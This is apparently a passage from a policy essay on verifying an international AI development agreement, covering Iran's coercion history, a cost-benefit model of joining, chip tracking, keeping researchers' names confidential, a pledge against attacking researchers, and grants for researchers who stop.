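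Nobody assassinated Iran's scientists while it was keeping to the agreement's limits. Each time the attacks resumed, Iran was exceeding those limits or in dispute with the IAEA, so the record does not show a compliant state being attacked. This is better evidence for the value of compliance than Iranian critics of the agreement usually admit. But compliance did not protect Iran from economic pressure, because the United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Manara Magazine (2026) argues that this destroyed the value of later American promises, since Iran had reason to doubt that complying again would bring a different result.

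Negotiating did not protect Iran from attack. The 2025 war began within two days of a planned round of talks, and the 2026 war began within two days of the end of a round. A state entering talks about AI might therefore want a promise that nobody will attack during the talks, since a promise that starts only when an agreement takes effect would come too late.

Who makes the promise also matters. Israel was not a party to the 2015 agreement. American pressure reportedly restrained it in 2013, but by 2026 the two countries were conducting a joint campaign. Similarly, a promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI researchers would protect those researchers less if either government could have an ally or a hired criminal attack them instead.

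Supporters of force can argue from the same events that Iran made concessions because it had seen the consequences of refusing. Iran signed the 2013 interim agreement after four killings and the damage Stuxnet did. It signed the Cairo agreement on inspections three months after the Twelve-Day War, and the memorandum with the United States after the 2026 strikes.

Force may well have contributed to each of these concessions. But Iran was also under heavy sanctions in 2013, and it was already negotiating before both wars began. The Cairo agreement lasted about two months and the memorandum less than one. The longest period of Iranian restraint followed an agreement that offered sanctions relief, when the killings had stopped. Three cases are too few to prove which approach works, but they fit Pauly's argument that a threat must come with a believable promise.

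According to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of Pauly's later book, strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time. Steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder to believe the promise not to attack if the other side complies. A state that has gathered agents, missiles and a list of names can attack either way. Saddam Hussein's government made fewer concessions as it came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions on Iraq.

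### When a state would accept limits

Barnett and Scher ask whether a believable promise of non-aggression, or a share in AI's benefits, could replace threats of sabotage with a verified agreement. A simple calculation shows how the promise and the share could work together.

Suppose a state that refuses an agreement keeps AI work worth V, but faces a probability p of an attack that would do harm H. Its expected result is V − pH. If it joins, it gives up the work, receives benefits worth B and faces a smaller probability of attack, q. Its expected result is then B − qH. Joining is better if B − qH is greater than V − pH, which is the same as:

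B + (p − q)H > V

The threat of attack gives the state a reason to join only to the extent that p and q differ. If compliance does not lower the risk, H drops out, and the state will join only if the benefits alone are worth more than the work it gives up.

The numbers below are invented and serve only as an illustration. H is 20 in every row.

| Situation | B | p | q | V | B + (p − q)H | Decision |
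|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable promise | 4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 10 | 11 | Joins |
| Disclosure of names makes attack more likely | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 8 | Refuses |
| Same risk, larger benefits | 7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 11 | Joins |
| Stronger threat, weaker promise | 4 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 10 | 9 | Refuses |
| Disclosure, but the state fears its own AI | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7 | 8 | Joins |

In the first row the state joins, because 11 is greater than 10. If inspectors' records help an enemy find its researchers and q rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the total falls to 8 and the state refuses. With these figures it would join only if q stayed below 0.1. The fourth row illustrates Pauly's dilemma. The threat against a state that refuses has grown from 0.4 in the first row to 0.6, but the state is less willing to join because the promise has weakened by more.

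The last row reflects an argument by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that uses game theory to study when a halt would serve a state's own interest. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing becomes the better choice for both if they think the harm from losing control of superintelligence would be large enough compared with the advantage of winning. How much a government gives up by pausing therefore depends partly on how much it fears its own project. Roussel and colleagues also identify cases in which both states prefer a joint pause to a race, but each worries that the other will cheat. Their model includes the gap between the two states, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about the technology. It has no variable for the risk of attack,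 so it does not capture the danger that disclosure might create.

Disclosure could also lower q, because a rival that can confirm a country has stopped dangerous work has less reason to attack it and is less likely to act on a false alarm. Iran's openness coincided with greater safety while the 2015 agreement lasted. If such an agreement collapses, the researchers named in disclosures are in more danger, because rivals still have the records and no longer have that reason for restraint.

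Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. The notice would give the other members time to react to new computing power, but it would not protect researchers whose names and skills another government already knew.

The calculation assumes that an attack does the same harm whether or not the state has joined. Leaders also rarely know p or q, and they may care more about prestige or domestic politics than any estimate of harm. Still, the calculation shows why negotiators should treat the safety of researchers as one of the terms of the agreement, because a small increase in the risk of attack can cancel out benefits that took years to negotiate.

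### Checking chips and power instead of people

Researchers are safest if inspectors never collect their names, so an agreement could rely as far as possible on checks of equipment, which require no record of what any employee knows. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so it is practical to track new ones from the factory. At large data centres, inspectors could use cameras and measure electricity use, heat and network traffic to help tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

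Some of the technology is already under study for export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a trusted server could check a chip's location by timing its response, since signals take longer to travel farther. Using such checks for exports would test them before a wider agreement depended on them. But they would only detect violations, and governments would still have to decide how to respond.

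*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a more ambitious idea, chips that could help a state prove that its AI will not threaten others. The state might, for example, guarantee that it will not develop technology to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Rivals would then have less reason to attack first, and the state could prove its restraint while revealing fewer secrets. However, a country could keep such a promise and still gain an overwhelming lead in technologies that nobody foresaw. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also points out that engineers have not yet solved several of the problems in proving to another country how an AI system will behave.

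Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for any such system. If AI systems take over most research, a hidden group of chips could do the work with few human experts, and interviews would reveal less. Tracking chips would then matter even more, and the case for collecting names would weaken. Until then, an agreement that restricts research would probably still need some information from people.

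### Keeping names confidential

Existing inspection bodies have rules for handling sensitive information. The IAEA must take every precaution to protect secrets it learns through its work, and its staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty banning such weapons, may interview a plant's staff in the presence of officials from the inspected country. The organisation's own staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave.

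These rules reduce leaks but do not prevent them. Hashemitabar's name, for example, appeared in the press in 2011. An AI agreement could reduce the damage from a leak by limiting the information collected. A researcher's home government might keep the register and give inspectors only each person's code number, employer and field. Inspectors could record whether an interview revealed a violation without recording everything the person knew. Software that reviewed a company's code could likewise report only possible violations.

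With code numbers, a government could cheat by leaving its best researchers off the register or sending impostors to the interviews, so inspectors would sometimes need to check identities. They might do this in person, in the researcher's own country, without taking copies. The MIRI draft would have to change to allow this, because its technical body currently passes everything to Washington and Beijing. The duty of secrecy should also continue after a state withdraws, though nobody could be sure that an intelligence service had destroyed its files.

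### A pledge against attack

India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Each side also promises not to encourage or take part in an attack indirectly, which covers attacks through armed groups. The agreement took effect in 1991, and since 1992 the two countries have exchanged lists of the installations and their locations every January, even though they have fought each other during that time.

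An AI agreement could include a similar pledge for declared data centres, which would give states a reason to declare them. But the India–Pakistan agreement protects buildings, so researchers would need a separate clause. It could forbid members to kill, kidnap or threaten anyone because of their AI work, or to threaten their families. The clause should also cover unregistered researchers, so that a government could not claim it was allowed to target anyone missing from a list.

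The MIRI draft would let a member take "Protective Actions" against a state or group that it credibly suspected of trying to build superintelligence. The draft's examples include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware and facilities. People are not among the examples, but the list is open-ended and nothing in the article on Protective Actions expressly rules out killing researchers. The members' council would review each action, and the other members would agree not to retaliate against a measured one. A country that had kept every rule could therefore face such actions because of a false accusation.

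The precedents in the commentary make the omission more serious. Scher and colleagues cite Israel's strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, but not its killing of scientists. As a precedent for controlling dangerous research, they cite the Allied mission that captured German nuclear scientists at the end of the Second World War. They do not propose assassinating anyone, and requiring attacks to be necessary and proportionate would rule out many abuses. Even so, an explicit ban on harming researchers would do little to weaken the proposal and would make it easier for states to hand over their names.

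A pledge not to attack researchers would be harder to enforce than a pledge not to attack data centres, because a murder is easier to disguise. Fear of retaliation supports the pledge between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and it would support one between the United States and China. Smaller members would need the larger ones to promise to respond to any attack on the smaller countries' researchers, and to agree in advance who would investigate a suspicious death.

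### Penalties on firms and states

Who bears the penalties also affects how much attention falls on individual researchers. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have to punish researchers and organisations severely enough to deter them, and Scher thinks prison sentences are plausible. Such laws would deter most researchers, since few want to become criminals, but they would also define the individual researcher as the source of the danger.

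An agreement could put more of the burden on companies and governments. A company that broke the rules might lose its chips or its licence to operate, and its executives might have to certify each quarter that it was complying, as American executives do for financial reports. A government that protected a secret project could face sanctions or lose access to new chips. The draft already allows sales of AI chips only to members, so a state would have a lot to lose by leaving.

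Penalties on companies would not stop a small group working outside any company, and a government running a secret project might continue despite sanctions, so some personal liability would probably have to remain. It could apply mainly to the people who order or fund banned work, because ordinary employees have less power to refuse and are often best placed to report it.

### Work for researchers who stop

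An agreement that ended some careers would also create unemployed experts whom a secret project could hire. Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow science centre for former Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent for finding such experts other work. AI researchers would be easier to place than weapons scientists, because many of their skills apply to medicine, materials science and other work that the draft would still allow. Some could also study how to make AI systems safe.

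The cost would be modest for large governments. Grants of $400,000 a year (an invented figure) for 5,000 people would total $2 billion a year. Rich countries could fund their own researchers, but poorer members might need help, and a secret project could still offer more. Officials would also need to check eligibility, a weakness of the American grants to former Soviet scientists.

Checking eligibility would create another list of people with sensitive skills. Universities or private foundations could award the grants and tell foreign inspectors only how many they had awarded, not who received them. But some researchers would refuse the grants out of ambition or distrust of the people running the scheme, and inspectors would be most interested in those researchers.
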